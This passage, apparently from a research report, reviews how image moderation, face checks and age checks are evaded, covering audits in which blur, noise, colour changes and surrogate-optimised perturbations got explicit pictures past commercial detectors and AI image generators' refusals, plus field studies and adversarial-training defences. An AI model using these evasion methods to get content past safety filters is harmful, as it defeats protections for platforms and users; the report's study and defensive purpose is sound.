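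Tests of presentation attacks do not cover injection attacks, in which images are inserted behind the sensor. A separate European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers those. An adversarial picture submitted as a file would count as an injection attack, but these tests, like those of presentation attacks, cover only the kinds of image that the laboratory tried. A buyer interested in adversarial examples should ask whether the testers had access to the model or its scores and optimised their attacks against it.

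### When no person is watching

Kilany and Mahfouz define dodging and impersonation as attacks that use changes people can't see, but an impostor at an unattended reader can also use visible ones. The faces that Kim and colleagues reconstructed looked unlike the victims, yet some scored higher than a second genuine photograph of the victim. Experiments that allow only invisible changes will therefore underestimate what an impostor can do at an unattended reader.

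At an unattended reader, the attacker still can't use just any picture, because the liveness check partly replaces a guard. It may reject a fake because of a reflection or a blurred ridge, including traces that a person would overlook. The liveness check therefore determines how much the attacker can change an input, and it can be stricter or looser than human eyesight.

Kilany and Mahfouz expect people who watch the check in person, as at an airport, to notice a mask or a photograph held up to the camera. The same applies when an employee reviews the pictures after someone opens a bank account remotely. An employee who saw one of the reconstructed faces next to the customer's own photograph would probably reject it at once, however high its score.

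## Audits of commercial moderation services

Many websites and apps send each upload to a moderation service run by a company such as Amazon, Google or OpenAI instead of training their own filters. The service returns labels or scores, and the website or app decides what to do with the upload. Outsiders cannot inspect the models behind these services, but anyone with an account can submit pictures to them. In an audit, researchers submit pictures and altered copies of them, then count how often the verdict changes.

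An audit tests the product that customers use, including any resizing or compression before a picture reaches the model. But researchers see only the service's answers, so they can rarely tell why a verdict changed.

### Which pictures to count

In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) audited OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. They tried seven alterations that require no surrogate model and no knowledge of the target: two kinds of blur, two kinds of random noise and three fixed colour changes. They compared the services on 1,000 pornographic pictures drawn at random from a collection of more than 500,000.

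Each service flagged between 912 and 985 of the unaltered pictures. The researchers included only these in their results, so that pictures a service had already missed would not be counted as evasions. This also avoids disputes about labels, because a picture labeled unsafe in a research collection may be acceptable under a provider's policy.

A weakness of this rule is that it records changes in only one direction. Suppose a service's scores shift slightly at random whenever someone edits a picture. Some flagged pictures just above the threshold will fall below it, and some accepted pictures just below it will rise above it. An audit that follows only the flagged pictures will count the first group as successful evasions and miss the second. Random shifts could therefore explain much of a 1 per cent success rate, but they could hardly explain a rate of 30 per cent.

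The researchers also had to convert Amazon's and Google's answers into "safe" or "unsafe". They treated a picture as unsafe if Amazon's service returned any moderation label. The labels listed in AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* include swimwear, alcohol and gambling. An altered explicit picture labelled only as swimwear would therefore count as caught, although a platform that blocks only explicit material would let it through. The audit may understate the risk for such a platform.

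### Colour changes and noise

The fixed colour changes reversed between 0.8 and 44 per cent of the verdicts, depending on the change and the service. The rate was below 9 per cent in all but one of the nine combinations. With more than 900 pictures per service, sampling error is at most about 4 percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the gap between 44 per cent and the other rates.

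Blur and noise are harder to compare because they come in different strengths, and enough of either will get any picture past a filter by making it unrecognisable. Alecci and colleagues therefore set a minimum similarity between the original and the altered picture. For each picture, they used the most heavily altered version they had tested that met this minimum. With the minimum set at a moderate 0.6, one kind of noise reversed between 30 and 46 per cent of the verdicts across the three services.

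Their measure, multi-scale structural similarity, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures at several levels of detail. Identical pictures score 1. To get a sense of what 0.6 means, consider a small patch at a single level of detail. If the noise is unrelated to the picture and leaves the average brightness unchanged, the score is roughly

2V / (2V + N),

where V is the variance of the brightness in the original patch and N is the variance of the noise. The score falls to 0.6 when N is 1.33 times V, which means that the noise varies more than the picture underneath it. For comparison, take a patch whose brightness has a standard deviation of 30 levels out of 255. Moving each pixel up or down at random by 8 levels, the common perturbation budget, gives a score of about 0.97.

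Pictures at the 0.6 limit are therefore visibly noisy. Alecci and colleagues claim only that people can still recognise the content, which is what matters to an uploader, but they did not test this with viewers.

The similarity score is not a reliable substitute for such a test. In a photographic negative, every light area becomes dark, so the part of the score that measures contrast and structure would be close to −1, the worst possible value, even though people can usually tell what a negative shows. The researchers did not apply the similarity limit to the fixed colour changes, one of which produces a negative.

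They also measured how strong an alteration had to be to change the verdict of OpenAI's service, this time without any similarity limit. For each type of blur or noise, the verdict changed for 86 to 100 per cent of the flagged pictures at one or more of the strengths they tried. These figures are a poor guide to real uploads, because the alterations may have ruined some of the pictures and an uploader would have needed several attempts to find the right strength.

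### Other kinds of harmful picture

The audit involved about 600,000 queries, most of them to OpenAI's service, which is free. This number can give a false impression of the sample size, since the comparison between services rests on fewer than 1,000 flagged pictures for each. The additional queries let the researchers test OpenAI's service on other material:

| Collection | Pictures submitted | Flagged before alteration | Verdicts reversed by fixed colour changes |
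|---|---|---|---|
| Pornographic pictures | 1,000 | 912 | 1–8% |
| Sexual, violent and self-harm categories of UnsafeBench | 3,010 | 704 | 16–35% |
| Hateful Memes, a collection published by Meta | 11,605 | 1,337 | 14–21% |

Within the UnsafeBench categories, alterations reversed verdicts most often for self-harm and least often for violence. One possible reason is that some kinds of picture score closer to the threshold before alteration, so a smaller change is enough to reverse the verdict. The published results do not include scores, so they cannot confirm this.

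According to OpenAI, the service detects hate and harassment only in text, and gives a score of 0 in those categories to any picture submitted without accompanying text. Alecci and colleagues submitted each meme as a picture alone, so the service must have flagged the 1,337 memes for something else, such as violence or sexual content. The reversals therefore do not show how well a hate-speech filter would withstand the same alterations.

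Alecci and colleagues conclude that replacing older classifiers with services built on large general-purpose models does not alone make moderation secure. Their results support this for OpenAI's service, which is based on GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). The results do not show whether such services are more or less robust than older ones, because Amazon and Google have not published enough to establish which type of model they use.

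### Explicit pictures that a model takes for toys

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues audited commercial systems with images altered using surrogate models. They ran projected gradient descent on several public versions of CLIP at once to move each picture's embedding towards that of a harmless one. This approach dates from 2016, and they chose an old method to establish a minimum for what attackers can achieve.

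Researchers began with ten explicit pictures that two commercial nudity detectors had flagged with an average confidence of more than 98 per cent. They made ten altered versions of each picture, shifting it towards a different image each time, five of dolls and five of teddy bears, and changing no pixel by more than 8 levels. Neither detector flagged any of the 100 altered pictures, and both rated them "neutral" with an average confidence of about 91 per cent.

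Bethany and colleagues found a much weaker effect with similar budgets, perhaps because their small surrogate resembled commercial models less closely than CLIP does. The two studies also tested different detectors, and those in the newer study may have been weaker.

The 100 pictures come from only ten originals, so they are not 100 independent tests. If all ten versions of an original tend to succeed or fail together, the result is closer to ten successes out of ten. A detector that caught a quarter of such pictures would miss ten independent ones in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

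Zhang and colleagues then asked three AI image generators to turn the pictures into cartoons. The generators had refused every original, but they accepted 70 to 100 per cent of the altered versions, depending on the generator and the type of toy. The researchers confirmed that the resulting cartoons were still explicit. They suggest that the safety check relies on the embedding, which resembles a toy's, while the part that draws the new picture uses the visible content.

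### Photographs of public figures

Some services restrict what people can do with pictures of celebrities and politicians, which requires a model to recognise them. Zhang and colleagues altered photographs of ten public figures to move each one's embedding towards that of each of the other nine, giving 90 pairings. They asked four models who was in each picture. The models failed to name the right person in 84 to 96 per cent of cases and named the target in 22 to 54 per cent. Face readers show a similar gap between dodging recognition and impersonating someone else.

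The test excluded Claude and GPT models because they refuse to identify people in photographs. The results do not include a success rate for the unaltered photographs, so the 84 to 96 per cent may include cases where the model would have failed to name the celebrity even in the original picture.

A related experiment has better controls. One image generator refused every request to depict real public figures in a new scene but accepted the same requests for AI-generated faces. When the researchers moved photographs of ten public figures towards ten artificial faces, the generator accepted 86 of the 100 altered pictures. Most of the sampled results clearly showed the intended person, but some only resembled them, so the rate of useful evasions was somewhat lower than 86 per cent.

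### Comparing the two audits

| | Alecci and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Visibility of the change** | Obvious for some colour changes and for strong noise | Often faint, but sometimes noticeable at high resolution |
| **Effort** | One ordinary edit | A long calculation on several surrogate models |
| **Original pictures** | 1,000 for the comparison between services | Ten in the nudity test and ten in the naming test |
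| **Choice of pictures** | Random sample of a large collection | Chosen by hand |

The success rates of the two audits measure different things. Alecci and colleagues used a random sample, so they can estimate how often a simple edit would work on a typical pornographic picture from that collection. Zhang and colleagues show that an attacker who prepares carefully can succeed nearly every time with some pictures. They say that they did not select only successful examples, but some pictures, such as those with prominent writing, are harder to disguise. An uploader can choose which toy to imitate, but usually wants to post a particular banned picture and can't swap it for an easier one.

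Even a low success rate can be useful to someone who has many pictures and doesn't care which ones get through. At 1 per cent, about ten of 1,000 uploads would pass. Someone trying to post one particular picture would need a much more reliable method.

The faint traces are hard to avoid. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the budget from 8 levels to 4, the four models hardly ever named the chosen wrong person. In another test, they showed three chatbots an original portrait of an AI-generated woman beside its altered copy. The chatbots described two different people, but when asked which picture had been manipulated, all three picked the altered copy because of its visible noise.

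Visible traces matter most when the attacker wants to deceive a person as well as a model, for example with a false product picture. They matter much less to an uploader of pornography, since the audience will tolerate some noise and a human moderator would recognise the content either way. The hidden writing studied by Li, Ma and colleagues is a stronger case, because people are meant to notice it.

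### Newer models and retests

The moderation services have changed less than the chatbots. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), dated 2 June, still describes the model released in September 2024. Its accuracy figures date from that release and cover only text, so they cannot be compared with results for altered pictures. Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* list no update to SafeSearch after December 2024, and AWS (2024) announced Amazon's improved image moderation model in February 2024. The findings of Alecci and colleagues are therefore likely to remain relevant until the providers replace these models.

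A provider could replace its model with little notice. Google announced a new model in December 2024 and allowed 90 days before it became the default. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service and warns customers that they may have to adjust their thresholds. Amazon's last major update also renamed and divided many categories, so the same picture can receive a different label even if the new model is no better or worse at recognising it. Anyone who repeats an audit has to separate such changes from gains in robustness.

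The general models that Zhang and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all have successors, but nobody appears to have published a test of the same altered pictures on the newer models. The closest experiment is in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), by Jia, Qin and colleagues. In August 2026 they tested three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash on 1,000 pairs of everyday pictures, altering one picture in each pair so that a model would describe it as the other. Their new method succeeded for 56 to 81 per cent of the pairs, and two earlier methods for about 25 to 71 per cent.

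These rates are not directly comparable with those of the audits. Jia and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 levels, twice the limit in Zhang and colleagues' main tests. Jia and colleagues also asked for descriptions rather than safety verdicts, and used another language model to judge whether each description was close enough to count.

They had, however, tried the same method on the same pairs with slightly older models, which gives a fairer picture of progress:

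| Provider | Older model | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 70% (GPT-5.5) | 56–61% (three versions of GPT-5.6) |
| Anthropic | 82% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 76% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Google | 78% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 81% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |

The two earlier methods succeeded about 45 per cent of the time against the older OpenAI model, but only 25 to 32 per cent of the time against the newer ones. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) also found that small GPT-5 models were more robust than small GPT-4.1 models when asked whether a picture matched a text. Some newer models may therefore resist known attacks better, but attackers have improved their methods too. The new method succeeded more often against the newer OpenAI models than the two earlier methods had against the older one.

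Altered pictures can also fool finished products, despite any processing those products add. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which three chatbots, used through their ordinary web pages, described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. It reports these as individual cases, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often they work.

### How the providers responded

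Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, on 3 February 2026. They offered to wait two months before publishing but received no response. Alecci and colleagues mention no reply from the three providers they audited.

InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) reports that the security company Mindgard used a modified text prompt to make ChatGPT produce violent and sexualised pictures. OpenAI responded in June 2026, saying that it had added safeguards and that it combines automated moderation with human review. Mindgard's researchers then said they had found other ways around the restrictions. The case involved no altered pictures, but it suggests that a provider may block one reported method without fixing the weakness behind it.

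### From a verdict to a platform's decision

A platform might still remove a picture whose alteration changed a service's verdict in an audit. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". A platform can set its own threshold and add the other filters, human moderators and account checks described earlier. The protection from additional filters depends on whether the same alteration defeats them all, which an audit of separate services cannot show.

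Account checks protect a platform less if it uses a public moderation service, because an attacker can open an account with the same service, test different versions of the content there and upload only the one that passes.

These audits do not count the harmless pictures that a service blocks, so a provider could improve its results by flagging more pictures of all kinds.

These tests include no child sexual abuse material, the most serious category. OpenAI forbids customers to submit known examples and offers a separate classifier for suspected cases only to approved organisations. Audits that use legal pornography cannot measure how well that classifier would recognise altered pictures.

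## What evaders do in practice

The audits show what disguised inputs could do to a moderation service, but not whether anyone outside a laboratory makes them. Researchers have looked for real examples on social networks, in a security company's records and in catalogues of incidents. Almost everything they found was crude, and they disagree about what this implies.

### Why hide the change at all?

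In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service that someone could attack only with changes nobody can see, and found none. They worked in the field themselves, and one of them, Ian Goodfellow, had helped introduce the fast gradient sign method.

One example is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past software that compares the stream with the copyrighted original. The viewers want to see the fight and will put up with odd cropping or a wide border, so they are effectively cooperating with the streamer. In practice, pirates crop videos or film a television screen.

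Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker has to preserve:

| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody can tell the altered input from the original. | None found |
| The particular content survives. | The boxing match, or an intimate picture posted to harass someone |
| The input looks genuine to an onlooker. | A disguise worn past security guards |
| Some content of the right kind survives. | Spam, or any shocking picture posted to provoke people |
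| There is no requirement. | Unlocking a stolen phone in private |

Laboratory experiments that allow only small changes to the input are closest to the first row, while people who upload banned material fall mostly in the second and fourth.

Anyone who wants to confuse self-driving cars at a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes less effort than the subtle alterations researchers often imagine. Similarly, an impostor facing both a camera and a guard would prefer a good prosthetic mask, which may deceive both, to patterned glasses that deceive only the camera.

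Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable change has advantages. The attacker can deny having made it and may be able to use it for longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who can't hide the change can still try a visible one. This argument only covers what attackers need, and uploaders might use invisible changes just for convenience if a free program made them at the press of a button.

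### Phishing pages that puzzled a detector

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence from industry. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples.

Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company whose software uses deep learning to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. In July 2022, the software could not classify 9,000 pages with confidence, so experts had to check them by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades. They published screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

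ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American research organisation MITRE, has an entry on evasive phishing pages. According to a copy of the entry on the website PromptRiskDB, the most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 cases), blurring its logo (23) and cropping the logo (20). These pages evaded the model that compared pages by appearance, but other parts of the system caught them.

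Facebook's spam filter has a similar structure, according to Apruzzese and colleagues. Its first layers stop large-scale attacks, including repeated test submissions, and few items reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The verdict also comes late, so a spammer learns little from it.

The researchers also examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Counting queries, the usual laboratory measure of the effort an attack takes, therefore leaves out the time people spend on it.

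The evidence from the phishing detector is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The 9,000 samples were only those the detector was unsure about, so they would have excluded any well-optimised page that passed with high confidence. On whether real attackers compute gradients, the researchers said they "cannot prove it (yet)".

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it cites earlier work led by Apruzzese and adds no new observations.

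*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could also optimise without gradients, using random search. The contest teams also searched systematically, but by hand.

### Altered pornography on two Chinese platforms

*Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) is the most thorough field study of disguised pictures. The researchers collected about 4.04 million images in 2018 from Baidu Tieba, a large Chinese forum, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging service, both of which prohibit explicit content. They looked for pornographic pictures used as advertisements, usually for sexual videos, websites or apps.

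Their detector, Malèna, took advantage of two limits on the advertisers. An advertisement has to include a contact, so Malèna kept only pictures with writing or a QR code. It also has to leave something visible to attract customers, so Malèna located each person in the picture and examined that region separately, where it was harder to hide everything. Malèna then kept a picture only if at least one of four widely used nudity detectors missed it.

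This procedure found 4,353 pictures, or about 1 in 930, and the researchers describe them as confirmed. In an earlier test, Malèna had wrongly flagged 21 of 250 ordinary pictures. At that rate it would have flagged more than 300,000 of the four million by mistake, so either the test pictures were unusually difficult or someone removed the errors afterwards.

Many pictures combined several alterations:

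| Alteration | Share of pictures |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Objects covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blur | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 3.0% |
| Transparency or overlay | 1.0% |

All four detectors missed the same 35.6 per cent of the pictures. Each caught between 28.5 and 39.7 per cent. If their failures had been independent, only about 19 per cent of the pictures would have escaped all four, so the detectors tended to miss the same pictures. A platform that adds a second or third filter may therefore catch fewer additional pictures than it expects.

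Yuan and colleagues also searched their collection for optimised examples, meaning clear pictures with almost invisible changes that got past all four detectors, but found none. To check that Malèna could detect such pictures, they made 200 adversarial examples against one of the detectors, and Malèna flagged 196. They concluded that the advertisers probably relied on a fixed set of tricks.

This is the best evidence that optimised changes were rare, because the researchers searched for them with a tool they had tested. But examples had to defeat all four detectors to be included, which may have excluded those made to defeat only one. Nearly half the pictures also had noise, and it is hard to tell by eye whether visible noise is random or calculated.

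The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of pictures suggests, because many came from the same campaigns. The three largest campaigns produced 56 per cent of the pictures, and in the largest, 1,238 of 1,325 were versions of the same image. The researchers identified 19 campaigns with more than ten pictures each. If one campaign in seven used optimised changes, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that none of these 19 did.

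The advertisers also disguised their contact details. They replaced the names of messaging apps with emoji, slang or similar-sounding characters. A common open-source scanner could not read 595 of the 1,430 QR codes, but WeChat, the app their customers used, could read them.

Advertisers who got past a filter sometimes lost their accounts later. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts involved, while 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active.

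The results may not apply outside China. In a smaller search of 80,000 Twitter images, the researchers found only six disguised pictures, or about 1 in 13,000. The researchers suggest that strict censorship gives Chinese advertisers more reason to disguise their pictures.

### Obfuscated writing on Instagram

Before testing captchas against moderation software, Conti and colleagues surveyed how Instagram users were already disguising text. They chose six English and Italian pages and four hashtags, all devoted to memes or adult material, and looked at the latest 100 posts on each page and the latest 1,000 English posts under each hashtag, 4,600 posts in all.

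The most common feature was a complicated background behind the text, which appeared in 14 to 77 per cent of the posts, depending on the source. Slang appeared in 1 to 26 per cent, emoji replaced words in up to 23 per cent, and numbers or symbols replaced letters in up to 15 per cent.

These figures are not rates of evasion, because the researchers counted anything that might confuse a moderation system, whether or not the post was harmful. A meme with writing over a photograph, for example, counts as having a complicated background even if its maker never thought about filters. Emoji, symbols, misspellings and objects covering letters appeared mainly on swear words and sexual terms, which is stronger evidence of intent, although people also mask swear words out of politeness.

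### The Christchurch video

In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. The company removed the video and began matching uploads against the video's hash. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reports that Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours. It blocked more than 1.2 million of them at upload, but roughly 300,000, or one in five, appeared on the site before being removed.

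Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the New Zealand attack video. In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Rosen attributes them to two groups. One kept uploading versions edited to defeat the matching system. The other, larger group unintentionally made copies that were harder to match, for example by filming a television or recording a computer screen. Websites also re-cut the video to attract visitors.

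Many of the people who posted the 300,000 copies weren't trying to evade anything, and some wanted to condemn the killings, so the figure is not a count of evasion attacks. Still, the case shows that ordinary copying can introduce enough changes to defeat a matching system, which supports Gilmer and colleagues' view that crude methods are enough.

Facebook responded by also matching the soundtrack, which was often unchanged even when the picture was very different. But the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reports that some copies were still on Facebook a year later. The company's totals include only the copies it found.

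The original broadcast was not disguised. Rosen explains that it did not trigger Facebook's automatic detection because the company had too few examples of such videos to train on.

### What a successful disguise leaves behind

Researchers can study a disguise only if a person or a system detects it. The phishing pages were found because a detector gave uncertain results for them. In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) studied messages that had got past every filter at five companies over ten months. They knew of these messages only because the recipients had reported them.

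Disguised pornography is even less likely to be discovered this way, because people who want to see it have no reason to report it. If the alteration is invisible, a moderator who finds the picture may assume the filter simply made a mistake.

Suppose uploaders post 900 crudely altered pictures and 100 optimised ones. If platforms and users recognise 30 per cent of the crude disguises but only 2 per cent of the optimised ones, researchers will have 270 crude examples and 2 optimised ones to study. Optimised pictures will seem to make up less than 1 per cent of disguises when they really make up 10 per cent.

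Because of this bias, a collection of reported cases is weak evidence of whether optimised evasion is common or rare. An active search, such as the one on Tieba and Weibo, is much more informative, but that search is eight years old.

### Cheaper tools and suspicious onlookers

The main field studies cover 2018 to 2022. Optimised changes have since become easier to make, because anyone can now download large public models to use as surrogates. In the 2026 audits, such surrogates were enough to get explicit pictures past two commercial nudity detectors.

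Crude disguises take little effort, since any phone can add blur or noise. Optimising a disguise is worthwhile mainly when an attacker needs one particular picture to get through or has to deceive a person as well as a filter. The newest disguises from real platforms still look crude. For example, many of the Chinese posts that EvoHarmBench draws on relied on tricks such as sound-alike characters.

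Phishing gives some idea of what onlookers notice, because the victim has to believe that the page is genuine. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023), Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues showed 126 people real phishing pages that had evaded a detector. Some pages deceived most participants, while others were easy to recognise. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues found that most altered pages deceived people about as well as unaltered ones, but that people noticed certain changes, such as typing errors.

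A victim who can't compare a disguised page with the original may blame a blurred logo on a slow connection or poor design. The attacker therefore only needs the page to look genuine, which is easier than making the changes invisible. Invisibility matters more when the viewer has the original, as when a bank employee compares a submitted face with the customer's photograph. It also matters to an attacker who wants to keep using the same method, because a platform that never notices the disguise won't train its filter to recognise it.

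### Children and age checks

Surveys can reach evaders whom no filter caught. Two British surveys took place after July 2025, when the child-safety duties of the Online Safety Act came into force. The Act requires services to use "highly effective" checks to keep children away from the most harmful material. Ticking a box or typing a birth date doesn't qualify, but showing an identity document or having software estimate a person's age from their face can qualify.

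Internet Matters, a British online-safety charity, surveyed families for *The Online Safety Act* (2026). The government commissioned the other survey, BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026).

| | Internet Matters | BMG Research |
|---|---|---|
| **Children surveyed** | 1,270, aged 9 to 16 | 2,299, aged 11 to 17 |
| **Dates** | September–October 2025 | May 2026 |
| **Had got past an age check** | 32% | 39% |
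| **Had given a false birth date to do so** | 13% | About 11% |

The higher total in the second survey does not necessarily mean that evasion increased, because the children were older. In the sample, 24 per cent of children had posed as someone old enough. BMG Research reports that 45 per cent of this group gave a false birth date, which is the 11 per cent of the whole sample shown in the table.

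Few children used disguises. Of those who had posed as someone older, 6 per cent had used altered images or changed their appearance, which is about 1.5 per cent of all the children. Only 26 per cent of all the children had ever encountered a check that estimated age from a face, so up to 6 per cent of those with a reason to try a disguise could have used one. The published figures don't separate altered image files from physical disguises, or show how often either failed.

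In the BMG survey, 53 per cent of children had chosen a website, app or game because it had no age check or an easy one, and 10 per cent had got past a check by changing their apparent location. According to Internet Matters, 17 per cent of parents had helped their child past a check and another 9 per cent had knowingly let it happen.

Both surveys rely on children's own accounts, and most of the children answered on a device handed to them by a parent who had just answered questions on it. Some may have hidden what they did or exaggerated it.

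Internet Matters quotes a mother who said an age check judged her 12-year-old son to be 15 after he drew on his face, a story that featured prominently in news reports. The Age Verification Providers Association's *Response to Internet Matters report* objects that such stories came from the focus groups, not the survey. The association represents companies that sell age checks, but it says Internet Matters confirmed this. It blames poor implementations for any disguise that works.

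The drawing may have made no difference, since an error of three years is normal for an undisguised face. In the age-estimation results that NIST published in 2024, the best software misjudged ages in visa photographs by an average of 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in 2014.

Errors of this size matter more than disguises if a service sets its threshold at the legal age. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve, average 3.1 years in size, and are as likely to be too high as too low. About 30 per cent of 16-year-olds would then appear to be 18 or older. If the service required an apparent age of 25 and asked everyone else for a document, about 1 per cent of 16-year-olds would pass without one. Real rates for teenagers may differ, because the average covers other ages and visa photographs are better than most selfies.

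Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* says that age checks increased significantly in the first six months, but presents its results as early findings rather than a verdict. Ofcom also found that the number of daily users of apps that can hide a person's location doubled to about 1.5 million when the duties began, then fell to 900,000 by November, though nobody knows how many of those users were children.

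### Fraud against face checks

No official body appears to publish how often people attack face or fingerprint readers with fakes or injected images. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases and from counts by companies that sell protection against these attacks.

MITRE (2023) cites losses of more than $77 million from an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system. According to the copy of MITRE's catalogue on PromptRiskDB, two people in China began the scheme in 2018. They got into a local government's tax system by hijacking the camera feed, set up a shell company and sent false invoices. MITRE calls this an adversarial attack, but the catalogue describes an injection attack and doesn't mention any calculated change to the images.

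Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* reports that MITRE accepted a case into its ATLAS catalogue in which the attackers were security testers at iProov, a company that sells face verification. The case shows what the testers considered possible, not something that criminals did, so counting the catalogue's entries would not give a crime rate.

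A vendor's count of the attacks it has stopped can also rise when the number of attempts does not. Suppose criminals make 1,000 injection attempts a year, and a vendor's detector recognises 200 in the first year and, after improvements, 600 in the second. The vendor could truthfully announce that detected attacks had tripled. Winning new customers would also raise the count. To estimate the real rate of attacks, someone would have to record all login attempts and later check, for example against fraud complaints, how many impostors had got in.

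## Tests of defences

A test of a defence is informative only if the attacker knows about the defence and tries to get around it. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. Adversarial training has held up best against such attacks, although it makes models less accurate on ordinary inputs.

### Training on the worst change

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a nested problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ].

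Finding the inner maximum is the same problem the evader has to solve. The trainer attacks the current model, adjusts θ so that the model classifies the altered pictures correctly, and then attacks the new model. If each attack takes ten steps, every update needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

The toy filter with 10,000 weights shows why this reduces accuracy. Changes of 0.03 per pixel can lower its score by 3. If it used only 1,000 of the pixels, with the same weights, those changes could lower its score by only 0.3, but it would lose whatever information the other 9,000 pixels carried about ordinary pictures.

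Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured this cost for 186 robust models on RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every model with AutoAttack. The most robust models for three sets of photographs were:

| Photographs | Limit per pixel | Plain pictures correct | Altered pictures correct | Best ordinary model, plain pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 levels | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
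| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 levels | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 levels | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

These figures imply attack success rates of about 20, 40 and 21 per cent. This is a large improvement, because an ordinary model would usually get almost none of the altered pictures right. The last column exaggerates the loss of accuracy, because the best ordinary models also have better designs. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The newest models in the ranking date from 2024.

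The protection is also narrow. Zhang and colleagues point out that adversarial training does not carry over to other kinds of change and becomes impractical for very large models. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the same ranking and found an average gap of 23.5 percentage points between results under one kind of limit on the change and results under several.

### Robust encoders for unsafe pictures

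Many filters rely on a shared encoder, so hardening the encoder could protect all of them. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested this on the detection of pornography. They started with an ordinary CLIP encoder f₀ and trained a copy f to

minimise the average of [ the maximum of ‖f₀(x) − f(x + δ)‖² over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ].

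The new encoder learns to give an altered picture nearly the same embedding that the old encoder gave the original. This training needs no labels, and software built for the old encoder can use the new one.

The detector compared each picture with 1,500 labelled examples and gave it the label of the most similar one. A third of the examples were harmless, a third pornographic, and a third suggestive pictures that served as a buffer between the two. The attacker, who knew the encoder but not the examples, changed each pixel by up to 8 levels to move the picture's embedding towards those of 16 other pictures of the desired kind.

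With ordinary CLIP, the detector recognised 91.6 per cent of the plain pornographic pictures but only 4.2 per cent of the altered ones. With the robust encoder, it recognised 92.2 per cent of the plain pictures and 75.0 per cent of the altered ones. The training had used a limit of 4 levels, so the encoder gave some protection against larger changes than those it was trained on. Croce and colleagues also checked their robustness tests with longer attacks and a search without gradients, and neither was much more effective.

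The robust encoder was less successful with harmless pictures altered to look pornographic. With it, the detector still labelled 50.6 per cent of them harmless, compared with 1 per cent with ordinary CLIP, but labelled 34.2 per cent pornographic. Attackers could therefore still get other people's pictures blocked on a platform that used it.

*Defense That Attacks* found that attacks made on robust models transfer better to other models. A platform that adopts a published robust encoder therefore also gives attackers a good surrogate to develop attacks on.

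### When the attacker has different data

Benchmarks usually assume that the attacker has the defended model. In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) tested whether adversarial training still helps when the attacker's surrogate model differs from the target in training images, architecture or class balance. They ran more than 130,000 evaluations, combining these differences with ten training methods, including ordinary training. The tasks were simple, such as telling cats from dogs, and the 13 attacks included basic edits such as blurring and inverting colours.

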